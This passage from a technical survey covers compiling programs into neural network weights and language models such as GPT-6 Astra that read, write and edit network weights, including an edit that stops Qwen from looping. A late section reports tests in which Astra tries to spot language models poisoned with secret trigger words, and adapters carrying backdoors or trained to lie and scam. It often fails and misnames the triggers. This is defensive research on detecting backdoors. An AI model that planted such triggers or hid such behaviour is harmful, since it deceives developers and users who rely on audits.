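This is linear in the list. If a trained digit reader puts 0.7 on 2 and 0.3 on 3, the program above outputs 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3), and training can shift the proportions smoothly. The list is infinite in principle, so a working network must cut it off at some largest n.

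Velez-Ginorio and colleagues proved this compiler correct too. They tested it on a task in which the network reads a digit n and blurs the image vertically n times. They compiled the loop, and the network learned to read the digit and blur the image from training. This network learned faster and from less data than one without the compiled loop.

Every program in the extended language still stops. This makes the proofs possible, but it also means that some programs can be written in C but not in Cajal, including an interpreter for C.

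### An interpreter in the weights

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Compiling one into a network removes the need to compile each program separately, because the weights stay the same and the user supplies the program as input. ALTA's SUBLEQ interpreter works this way, as does the 13-layer looped transformer in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023). *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) uses formulas to set the 4.7 million weights of an eight-layer looped transformer that runs programs compiled from C. Each pass through the layers carries out one instruction. The network supports 22 kinds of instruction, and the default version holds programs of up to 928 instructions.

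Percepta's interpreter is a transformer that generates one token at a time, like a language model. Tzamos (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* that an existing compiler first translates a C program into WebAssembly, a simple instruction set. The transformer takes these instructions as input tokens and writes out each step of the computation. To add 3 and 5, the program puts 3 on a stack (a pile of values from which it can take only the top one), puts 5 on top, replaces both with their sum and outputs the result. The transformer's output records 3, 5 and 8, each with the change in the stack's height (+1, +1 and −1).

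A transformer can't alter the tokens it has already written, so it has to work out the current state from them. For quantities such as the height of the stack, it needs running totals. An attention head that scores all positions equally returns the average change in height, and multiplying this by the number of steps gives the current height. For example, an average change of 1/3 over 3 steps gives a height of 1. The whole transformer has seven layers, 18 heads per layer and a residual stream of 36 dimensions, which comes to about 64,000 weights, excluding those that encode and decode tokens.

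To read memory, a head must find the value that the program stored at a particular index. Each earlier position offers a pair of numbers called a key, and the current position forms another pair called a query. The score for a position is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers. A value stored at index j has the key (2j, −j²), and a head looking for index i uses the query (i, 1), so the score is

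2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The term (i − j)² is 0 when j = i and positive otherwise, so the correct index always has the highest score. For i = 3, the scores are:

| Index j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 6j − j² | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

One copy of the post gives the key as (2j, j²), without the minus sign. The score would then be 2ij + j², which increases with j, so the head would always pick the largest index. An independent rebuild also used a key with the minus sign.

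The correct index scores only 1 more than its neighbours, however large i is, so softmax would give each neighbour more than a third as much attention as the correct index. Percepta instead uses hard-max attention, which takes only the highest-scoring position and averages any ties. If a program has written to the same index twice, both entries have the same score, so the interpreter also needs a way to select the later one. Rounding limits the size of the memory, because 32-bit floating-point numbers can't represent every whole number above 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. The scores are close to i², so a gap of 1 can disappear once i passes 4,096. Larger memories need more precise numbers or a different encoding.

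### Faster lookup with two-dimensional heads

An ordinary attention head compares its query with the key at every earlier position, so each new token takes longer than the last. Over a million steps, that adds up to about 500 billion comparisons per head. Percepta avoids most of them by limiting each key and query to two numbers.

Each key is then a point on a plane, and the query is a direction. The position with the highest score is the point furthest in that direction. This point is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. Along the hull, the score rises to a peak and then falls. A search can therefore compare two neighbouring points, see which way the score is rising and discard everything on the other side. When this step is repeated, the lookup time grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so finding the best of a million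 points takes about 20 rounds.

The memory keys all lie on a parabola, so they are all on the hull, and limiting the search to the hull doesn't eliminate any of them. The saving comes from the single peak. The method also works in three dimensions, but it becomes less efficient as dimensions are added. Tzamos doesn't yet know how much a large language model would lose if all its heads had only two dimensions.

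### Compiled or trained?

Percepta compiled the interpreter into the weights, as *The Internalization of Computation* says. A post on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Can LLMs Be Computers*, says instead that Percepta trained it. The confusion may come from Tzamos's statement that "the model learns an interpreter", but his next sentence mentions the "compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". Percepta also describes its released code as a way to "compile programs directly into transformer weights", and *mlx-transformer-vm*, another developer's unfinished adaptation of that code, lists "analytical weight construction" among the parts it still lacks.

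A software architect working with an AI agent rebuilt a smaller version in a day and a half, using only the post. According to @austegard.com's *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, the rebuild has 12 kinds of instruction and 964 compiled weights. Its output matched an ordinary interpreter's token for token on every test program, including ones for Fibonacci numbers and parity. This confirms that the method works, though WebAssembly has about 200 kinds of instruction and the rebuild didn't test Percepta's own network.

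The pair also tried to train a transformer to do the same job. It learned to fetch the right two numbers from the stack but struggled to add them, and at best produced 39 perfect records out of 50. The compiled version worked immediately, so, as with ALTA's parity program, the architecture allows a solution that training failed to find.

The main objection to the project is that an ordinary computer runs programs much better. Percepta's transformer produces over 30,000 tokens a second and needs at most five per instruction, so it carries out roughly 6,000 to 30,000 instructions a second, while an ordinary processor carries out billions. A language model can already write a program and have a computer run it. Tzamos replies that the steps of the computation are then hidden from the model, whereas Percepta's transformer outputs every step. But an ordinary interpreter can also record its steps,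 and the record can be given to the model as input.

@austegard.com suggests that compiled weights are worthwhile only if gradients need to pass through the computation. Hard-max attention makes this difficult because it switches abruptly from one entry to another, a problem Cajal's mixed "if" avoids. A commenter in the online discussion *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference* (2026) defends the work on other grounds, seeing its main benefit as a fast form of attention that a model could switch on when needed.

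"A WebAssembly interpreter" is an accurate and very short description of Percepta's weights, but it helps predict the output only if one also reads the program in the input.

### Compiling from plain English

Other researchers use the word "compiler" for systems that turn a description in ordinary language into weights. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) built one for tasks that are easy to describe but hard to reduce to rules, such as deciding whether an email needs immediate attention. It outputs an adapter, a set of changes to the weights of a small language model that otherwise stays fixed. For each weight matrix W in the small model, the adapter supplies two thin matrices A and B, and the model uses W + BA in place of W.

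A language model with 4 billion weights first restates the description and adds a few examples. A second model of the same size, which Zhang and colleagues trained for the purpose, reads both texts. The system averages the second model's internal vectors into one. A small network turns that vector into proportions for mixing a shared library of matrices, and the mixture is the adapter. The small model, which has 0.6 billion weights, then runs with the adapter attached and the restated description in front of each input. Compiling takes about two seconds, and the adapter is a 23-megabyte file that works offline.

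Zhang and colleagues trained the compiler on 10 million examples that GPT-5.2 wrote, and tested it on descriptions it had not seen. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Small model with instructions only | 9.84% |
| Python code written by a language model | 35.81% |
| Small model retrained once for all tasks | 58.40% |
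| Model with 32 billion weights, instructions only | 68.70% |
| Small model with compiled adapters | 73.78% |
| GPT-5.2, instructions only | 96.09% |

GPT-5.2 has an advantage here because it also wrote the reference answers. On 1,618 user-submitted descriptions, the compiled adapters scored 50.68% and the 32-billion-weight model scored 51.85%, so the adapters' lead over the larger model did not hold on real requests. Nearly matching it is still impressive for a model that needs about a fiftieth of the memory.

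In *Compile by Training*, Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026) gave each function its own round of training. Their system starts from an adapter made by the fast compiler, uses larger models to write examples of the task, and trains the adapter on them for about a minute. On a set of difficult tasks for which the fast compiler had produced no exact matches, the system reached 83.6% "semantic accuracy". This is a different measure from exact matches, so the gain over zero is smaller than it looks.

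Neither system could have a correctness theorem like Cajal's, because such a theorem compares the network with what the source program means, and a phrase like "needs immediate attention" has no exact meaning. When people answered 100 of Zhang and colleagues' test examples, they agreed with the reference answers on 92, even though 98 of the descriptions seemed unambiguous. *Learning to Compile Programs to Neural Networks* takes an intermediate approach, starting from the text of an ordinary program and producing a network that imitates it. The source then has an exact meaning, so any disagreement between the program and the network is an error, but the network is still learned and nothing rules such errors out.

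### What each compiler guarantees

Cajal's theorem guarantees exact equality. A complete true-or-false program compiles to exactly (1, 0) or (0, 1), and computers can multiply and add 0s and 1s without rounding. The guarantee does not extend to trained parts.

Tracr's networks and Percepta's interpreter match their source programs only up to rounding. In a Tracr network, softmax leaves a tiny share of attention on positions that the program did not select. Percepta's lookup is mathematically exact, but a computer may round the scores. Small errors need not build up in Percepta's transformer, because it writes a whole token at each step and the next step starts from that token. But an error large enough to change a token may make everything after it wrong.

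Program-as-Weights and Compile by Training give users only an accuracy score on a test set, which is a poor guide to the accuracy of programs that combine several functions. Three functions in a row, each right 73.78% of the time, would all be right only about 40% of the time if their errors were independent. Some combinations do much better. Zhang and colleagues combined ten compiled functions into a system that chooses software tools, and it scored 93% on a standard test, but they had to run that test to learn how accurate the system was.

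## Can language models write and read weights themselves?

A compiler such as Tracr produces weights by fixed rules. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model could produce working weights without a compiler. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to say what small networks did, repair faulty ones and write new ones, all without gradient training. They call this weight-space programming.

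Their experiments gave Astra very different amounts of help. In some, Astra saw the weights as text and had to answer in one reply. In others, it could run Python code or request forward passes (runs of the network on chosen inputs). Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the original post presents them all as one ability, and sorted the experiments roughly as follows.

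| Task | Weights in network | Help beyond the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | none | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | none | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a car | 172,000 | none | 0% to 100% success |
| Write game-playing networks | 20,486 | none | 517 points at Breakout |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 forward passes | beat trained networks |
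| Name a text model's language | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Pick out a flattering language model | 270 million | Python | failed |
| Improve a language model's maths | 800 million | Python, 50 forward passes | 7.9% to 48.1% |

### Writing a network in one reply

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. The version in the experiment has a 10 × 10 grid and six kinds of object, so the network has 600 inputs. These feed two layers of 32 neurons each and then six outputs, one per move. That makes 600 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 6 = 20,416 weights, plus 70 biases. Astra received the game's source code and wrote all 20,486 numbers in a single reply.

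The network averaged 517 points over 1,000 games. For comparison, Takehi and colleagues trained a network of the same shape for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, and it scored 25. This comparison probably favors Astra, because other researchers have reported about 679 points with well-tuned PPO, although they may have counted points differently. On the games Asterix and Seaquest, Astra's networks scored 53 each, while PPO scored 55 and 89.

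*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* describes a three-day check of these results by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute. Their three Breakout networks from Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra averaged 66 on Asterix, slightly above the MIT result, and 26 on Seaquest, about half the MIT result.

Astra could have remembered a Breakout network from its training data, so the Turing researchers made two new versions of the game, one mirrored left to right and one upside down. A network Astra wrote for ordinary Breakout scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them. The networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both, so it must have worked from the rules it was given.

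The MIT Breakout network is very different from a trained one. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and it uses only six of the 32 neurons in the first layer. Two track the ball's direction, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Its weights range from 200 to 1,000, large enough to push each neuron fully on or off, like a logic gate. In a network trained with PPO, nearly all the weights are non-zero, and their median size is 0.08.

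Such a network can be turned back into code. The Turing researchers gave its weights to Astra and, separately, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. They let the models analyse the weights with Python but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs also showed that the network ignores the bricks.

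A language model that knows Breakout might write a good Breakout program without reading the weights. The researchers ruled this out by repeating the exercise with worse networks, including one that scored only 1 point. The decompiled programs also reproduced those networks' behavior, including their mistakes, in every tested state.

### Compiling a program or understanding weights?

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, concludes that Astra designs a program and then compiles it into weights. He considers this a real ability, but not evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training. Takehi and colleagues also say that Astra worked out a strategy first, so the disagreement is about what the result implies. They predict that language models will soon optimise network weights directly, instead of using methods such as gradient descent.

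The Turing researchers asked several models to write the same strategy both as Python code and as weights, and the results supported Maier's reading. The table gives average Breakout scores.

| Model | Released | As code | As weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 |
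| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 |

Models could write a strong program before they could write a strong network, and their programs always scored higher than their networks. Opus 5.5's average includes two runs in which it used up its output limit before writing any weights. Its one finished network scored 336. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) compares writing weights to writing machine code by hand, which is impressive but works less well than writing source code and compiling it.

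Language models are much worse at writing weights when there is no obvious program to compile. The Turing researchers asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Over three runs, its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82.0%, and a trained network of the same shape gets 96.7%. The first layer of Astra's design detected loops, bars and strokes, and the second matched these against several ways Astra imagined each digit could be drawn. Astra did equally well when asked for a network that recognises digits turned on their side, which again suggests it was designing the weights rather than remembering them.

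In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 set the 5,994 weights of a different digit network and gave it feedback on the network's accuracy after each attempt. The result resembled the hand-crafted image filters that researchers used before deep learning.

The car repair is harder to explain as compiling. A trained network had to back a car up before jumping a ramp, and it failed in all 256 attempts. Astra saw the weights and a recording of one failure, then changed 3.5% of the trained weights in one reply, without tools. The car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. However, Astra changed about 6,000 of the 172,000 weights, far more than the Breakout network needed for a complete strategy, so it may have added a new rule without understanding much of what was there. The evidence is also limited to one edit on one task.

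### Writing with feedback

Astra wrote a network of 1.5 million weights to play the board game Go, with the help of Python. When Astra had no forward passes to test its work, the network won 54% to 55% of 2,000 games against each of two small trained networks. When Astra had 50 passes to test and revise its work, the network won 81% to 84%. Against a trained network of its own size, it won 70% to 79% of games with the passes and 26% to 43% without them. According to Maier, the strategy is again a program, which tracks things like how many empty points surround each group of stones. Nobody played the network against an established Go program, or against the same strategy written as ordinary code.

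In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent writes code that sets a transformer's weights, sees how many of 200 examples the transformer gets right, and revises the code over 30 to 50 rounds. The agent must not use training and is asked for weights that a person can understand. A second agent checks afterwards for violations of these rules.

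Claude Opus 5.5 tried 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplication and sorting, twice each. All 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. The model usually reached 100% within the first tenth of its rounds and spent the rest shrinking the network. The smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 weights. Weaker Claude models also reached about 100%, but their smallest perfect networks had medians of 41,600 and 100,000 weights.

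The agent mostly used textbook algorithms. To find the greatest common divisor of A and B, it repeatedly replaces the pair with |A − B| and the smaller of the two, which leaves the divisor unchanged. Starting from 12 and 18, the pairs are (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. Each step takes three ReLU neurons, which can compute ReLU(A − B), ReLU(B − A) and A. The first two add up to |A − B|, and A minus the first is the smaller number.

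The network repeats this step 1,000 times, which is exactly enough for 999 and 1 but too few for 5,000 and 1. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only numbers of up to three digits, but a reader can predict this failure from the description of the network.

Language tasks were harder for the agent. Its networks beat always giving the most common answer on three of four tasks, but not on recognising paraphrases. They also needed around 190,000 weights, over a thousand times as many as the best algorithmic networks. The network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative has a neuron for each of 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses a positive phrase after a word like "not".

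Mehta and colleagues then tested whether short descriptions captured these networks. Opus 5.5 described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session of the same model rebuilt it from the description alone. Every rebuilt algorithmic network scored 100%, and the language networks lost about 1.4 percentage points on average.

The perfect scores are weak evidence by themselves, since Opus can solve these tasks without a description. Comparing the networks it built with and without a description is more informative. With a description, the rebuilt algorithmic networks had 1.74 times as many weights as the originals on average, and without one they had 2,043 times as many. On the language tasks, the correlation between the original and rebuilt networks' answers was 0.74 with a description and 0.51 without.

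These descriptions can be short partly because the reader already knows so much. A few words identify Euclid's algorithm to someone who has learned it. An agent also built these networks to be describable, and Mehta and colleagues note that their agents combine known ideas and have not built deep networks with many levels of features. A larger model, which predicts activity in the visual parts of the brain, lost more accuracy when it was rebuilt from a 185-word description. The correlation between its predictions and the measured activity fell from 0.488 to 0.451.

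Kim, in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, applied the idea to a whole language model. A language model wrote a program that fills more than 97% of the new model's storage with tables of statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text. Gradient descent then trained the other 103 million weights. The finished model predicted new text better than a model without the tables, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 46.4 instead of 52.1. But the tables record how often things occur in text, and the part of the model that determines how they are used still came from training.

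### Reading trained networks

Astra read the weights of four trained networks, which nobody had designed, and named the game each network played. The Turing researchers repeated this three times per network, and Astra and Opus 5.5 were each right in 12 of 12 cases. Both models fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so the answers did depend on the weights. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got correct answers from a much smaller model. In the Turing tests, that model was right in 50 of 132 cases with the original weights and 17 of 116 with shuffled weights.

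However, the prompt revealed a lot by labelling the inputs by role, such as "agent" or "obstacles". Each input corresponds to one cell of the grid. Goedecke showed that three lines of Python turn the first layer into a set of pictures. For each cell and role, the code squares the 32 weights leaving that input, adds them up and takes the square root. If an object never appears in a cell, that input is always zero, so training doesn't change its small starting weights. Large values therefore mark where the object does appear. In Breakout, the large values for the agent form a row along the bottom, which is the paddle.

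Astra seems good at seeing such patterns in lists of numbers. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it the colour values of an image as plain text, without saying how wide the image was or what it showed. Astra correctly guessed that it showed the jack of spades.

The Turing researchers trained networks on three games not in the original experiment to find out whether Astra could read more than the layout. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes in all three runs and named the game. An earlier network had learned to use only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them and avoiding the hitting action.

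In the second game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while the ship fires at it. Astra identified that the player must reach a moving target on the bottom row and dodge moving hazards, but it never identified that the ship fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger every time. In the third, the player stays on the middle row and the "up" and "down" actions fire shots. Astra inferred this in one run of three, reasoning that the two actions must do something other than move the player. It did not identify in any run that a missed shot wraps around the screen. Knowing where objects appear helps, but it would not be enough to predict how these networks play.

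Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, removed the helpful labels and gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 per network, with no tools. Some of its arithmetic was very good. It inferred that one network had been through about three training updates, and the true number was three. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it found that the output weights separate four classes (the vehicles) from the other six (the animals).

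Opus also named CIFAR-10 correctly, but it gave the same answer for networks trained on pictures of fast food and for a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. CIFAR-10 was still its best guess, with 45% confidence, after Ahmed scrambled the weights. When Ahmed changed the order of the ten outputs in another test, Opus still found the group of four, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong because it used the order it remembered. These are mostly single runs, and the model was not Astra, but they show how a correct answer about a famous dataset can come from familiarity.

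Astra did find some genuine mechanisms in trained text models when it had Python. It identified the attention heads that copy earlier text in three small transformers, and its lists exactly matched the heads identified by measurement. It found them by multiplying weight matrices, a method from Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper that the prompt did not mention. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* cites a comment by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who described Astra as "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research" and did not find this spooky.

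### The Qwen edit

In the best-known result, Astra changed 131,072 weights (0.016%) of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The original model's main problem was that it repeated itself. On 93% of the problems, it hit a limit of 32,768 tokens, usually without giving an answer. After the edit, it hit the limit on 33%.

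*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes how the edit works. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a productive piece of reasoning and a version that loops. It ran Qwen on them and averaged the residual stream over each kind of text. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction u in which the residual stream moves when Qwen is looping.

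The last step of an MLP layer adds up a set of vectors w₁, w₂, … in proportions that depend on the input. Each vector points partly along u, by an amount u · wⱼ. Astra replaced some of these vectors with

wⱼ − α(u · wⱼ)u

If α is 1, this removes the part that pushes Qwen towards looping. Astra settled on α = 6, which reverses the push and makes it five times as strong. It applied this to 64 vectors of 1,024 numbers in each of two layers, which gives the 131,072 changed weights. Accuracy on practice problems rose from about 9% to 55%. Removing a random direction from the same layers gave only 12.5%, so the choice of direction mattered.

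Finding the edit by trial and error took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including a service outage of nearly five hours, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*. Each of the 50 "forward passes" could include hundreds of examples. The Korean commentary *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) points out that the prompt mentioned repetition as an example of a fault to fix. A shorter prompt without this hint did poorly, but nobody tried it with all 50 passes, so it isn't clear how much the hint helped.

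Barry reproduced the effect with linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. He looked for the smallest change that pushes Qwen away from u on looping text and has almost no effect on productive text. The calculation took a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many weights. In one version, a simple repetition detector also supplied the direction, so no language model was involved.

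| Version of Qwen | Weights changed | MATH-500 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 60.4% |

Pushing a model's internal vectors along a chosen direction is called activation steering, and it predates this work. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra's edit is a special case of it. They credit Astra with one clever choice, which was to use short invented texts. These gave a much better direction than Qwen's own outputs. Goedecke thinks a competent human researcher would have done much the same.

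The edit removed an obstacle and did not teach Qwen any mathematics, as Takehi and colleagues say themselves. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with its long-form "thinking" mode off, the default setting. Takehi and colleagues also published a failed attempt on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, whose score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. They released every prompt, reply and piece of code from their experiments, which let others check and reinterpret the results within days.

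Astra ran only once for each budget of forward passes, and more passes did not always help. Qwen's instruction-following score was 49.0% after the 10-pass run but only 39.9% after the 25-pass run. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of work, found that models could write working control networks from scratch but lacked the precision to patch or compress language models without serious damage elsewhere.

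### Auditing a model from its weights

Takehi and colleagues suggest that language models could find hidden faults in other models by reading their weights. In their closest test of this, Astra had to pick which of two models had learned to flatter its users. It failed all four times when given only the weights. When it could also see the attention patterns on texts it chose, it was right about all three pairs, which would happen one time in eight by guessing.

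The Turing researchers tested the idea more directly. They trained language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them so that a secret trigger word made the model produce gibberish. Astra received a clean model and a poisoned one as plain text and had to identify the poisoned one without running code. In harder tests, it compared two adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. In some pairs, one adapter made the model lie or run a scam while the other gave it a harmless personality. In others, one adapter contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a keyword.

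Guessing would be right half the time. The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well by guessing, if the trials were independent.

| What Astra had to find | Correct | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned after training | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that lies or scams | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 | 89% |
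| The same, with more reasoning | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Only the 10 of 10 and 23 of 32 results are clearly better than chance, and both are narrow. The ten runs all used the same pair of models, and the 32 trials reused the same four adapters, so the second result is probably weaker evidence than the 1% figure suggests. Qwen3.8-27B, the smaller model, also identified the model poisoned throughout training in 23 of the 28 runs it finished, but did no better than chance on the other tests.

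Astra never found a trigger or described what a malicious model did. In the 10 successful runs, it noticed that some rare tokens had trained weights in one model and apparently untouched weights in the other, and concluded that these tokens were the trigger. Their weights had probably changed because the gibberish contained those tokens. For the model poisoned after training, it mostly pointed to the end-of-text token and concluded that someone had taught the model to stop early. A developer who relied on these explanations would have known which model to distrust in the first case but would have searched for the wrong trigger, and in the second case would have searched for the wrong behaviour.

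## Can a network be trained so that it reads back as code?

A decompiler, such as the one in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), has to work with whatever weights training produced. Researchers can avoid this problem by restricting the network before training so that every setting of its weights corresponds to a program. Training then selects one of these programs, which can be printed mechanically. This works for small networks on simple tasks, but the restrictions make training harder and don't guarantee that the program will be short.

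### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, built transformers of this kind, with operations modelled on those of RASP. The residual stream holds named variables, each with its own directions. It starts with `tokens` and `positions`, and each layer adds variables without overwriting earlier ones.

An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It has a table that gives, for each value of the query variable, the one value of the key variable to look for. The head attends to the nearest position that matches and copies the value variable from there. If nothing matches, it attends to the start marker. Other heads count the matching positions instead. Each MLP is a lookup table with two input variables, so if each variable has 8 possible values, the table has 64 entries. A final layer adds up scores for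 each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

During training, the head reads a mixture of variables, because gradient training can't directly make an all-or-nothing choice between, say, `tokens` and `positions`. To set the proportions, the network divides each variable's score by a number T, called the temperature, and applies softmax to the results. T falls from 3 to 0.01 over the course of training. With two variables whose scores are 2 and 1, the first gets 58% of the mixture when T is 3 and practically all of it when T is 0.01. Random noise in the scores makes the network try different choices early on. Training fills in the heads' tables in the same way. Afterwards, the system keeps the highest-scoring option for every choice and prints the result as Python, with an "if" statement for each row of a table.

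In the simplest test, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the network must output the number that followed that letter earlier. For "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. A network with two layers and one head in each made no errors on the test set. This is part of its program, with simpler names for the variables:

```
def look_back(here, there):
    if here == 2: return there == 1
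    if here == 3: return there == 2
    ...
previous = aggregate(select_closest(positions, positions, look_back), tokens)

def same_letter(token, before):
    if token == "a": return before == "a"
    if token == "b": return before == "b"
    ...
answer = aggregate(select_closest(previous, tokens, same_letter), tokens)
```

The first head copies the preceding token into `previous`. The second head attends to a position where `previous` is the current letter and copies the token there. In the example, the second head copies the 1 at the final "a", because the token before the 1 is "a". Elhage and colleagues had already found this two-step pattern in ordinary transformers.

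The full program also contains a mistake. At position 9, the first head attends to position 0 instead of position 8. This never affects the output, because position 9 always holds a letter and the second head uses only the copies made at numbers. As with ALTA's counting program, training therefore did not correct the mistake.

### What the restriction costs in accuracy

Friedman and colleagues next tried the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP, with inputs of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. They measured the share of output tokens that were right. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 networks of the same kind on these tasks and two versions of addition, and also measured how often the whole answer was right. The table gives the best network for each task.

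| Task | Tokens right (Friedman) | Tokens right (Lee) | Whole answers right (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Count tokens that are equally common | 98.40% | 98.41% | 97.45% |
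| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add numbers of one or two digits | – | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Ordinary transformers did better than the restricted networks on most of the seven original tasks, but not on the two counting tasks, probably because the restricted networks have heads built for counting. When Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum length and the number of different tokens to 16, both kinds of network usually got worse, but the restricted ones got much worse. In the hardest case they were more than 50 percentage points behind.

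In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) changed the training method and made the attention heads more flexible. Their networks reversed sequences with 99.99% accuracy at length 8 and 83.11% at length 16, but only 59.35% when the number of different tokens also rose to 16. They reported that accuracy on frequency ranking rose from 76.44% to 80.80%. When Lee and colleagues implemented the same changes, average accuracy on that task fell from 81.78% to 64.98%, so the improvement may depend on details of the set-up.

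The restricted networks look better on language tasks. On four text classification tasks, they came within three percentage points of small ordinary transformers and slightly beat them on two. But on three of the four, a simple model that only counts words came within about one point of the restricted network, so those tasks are a weak test of how much the restriction hurts performance.

The poor results at length 16 are mostly a failure of training. The restricted architecture can express a three-line program that reverses sequences of any length. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention heads and the MLP's choice of inputs by hand to match this program and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9% accuracy and the third reached 80.8%. When they also trained the second head's choice of variables, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%.

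Sharpening the choices can also make a working network much less accurate. An addition network by Lee and colleagues got 90.50% of answers right while it was using mixtures, but the program printed from it at that point got only 14.16% right. After further training as the temperature fell, the network itself got only 56.12% right.

### Fitting formulas to the parts

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed the Discrete Transformer, whose residual stream holds ordinary numbers instead of categories. Each head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP computes one number from two. As before, training lowers a temperature until every choice selects a single option.

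Zhang and colleagues derive the code from recordings of the trained network running rather than by translating its weights. For each head, they test whether it always reads from a fixed number of places back, or whether it finds the largest or smallest number in a recent stretch of the input. For each MLP, they use symbolic regression, which searches many possible formulas for one that fits the recorded inputs and outputs. They then start from the network's output and replace each variable with its formula until only the input is left.

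One network learned to compute the XOR of the current bit, x, and the previous bit, y. The extracted code amounts to

v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y

This expression is hard to recognise as XOR, but multiplying it out and rounding gives x + y − 2xy, which matches XOR on all four pairs of bits.

The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for an earlier method for recurrent networks. The earlier method can't handle fractional numbers, but the new one recovered accurate formulas for five tasks that use them, such as finding the height of a falling object. The worst failure was a physics task called `magnetic`, at 2% accuracy.

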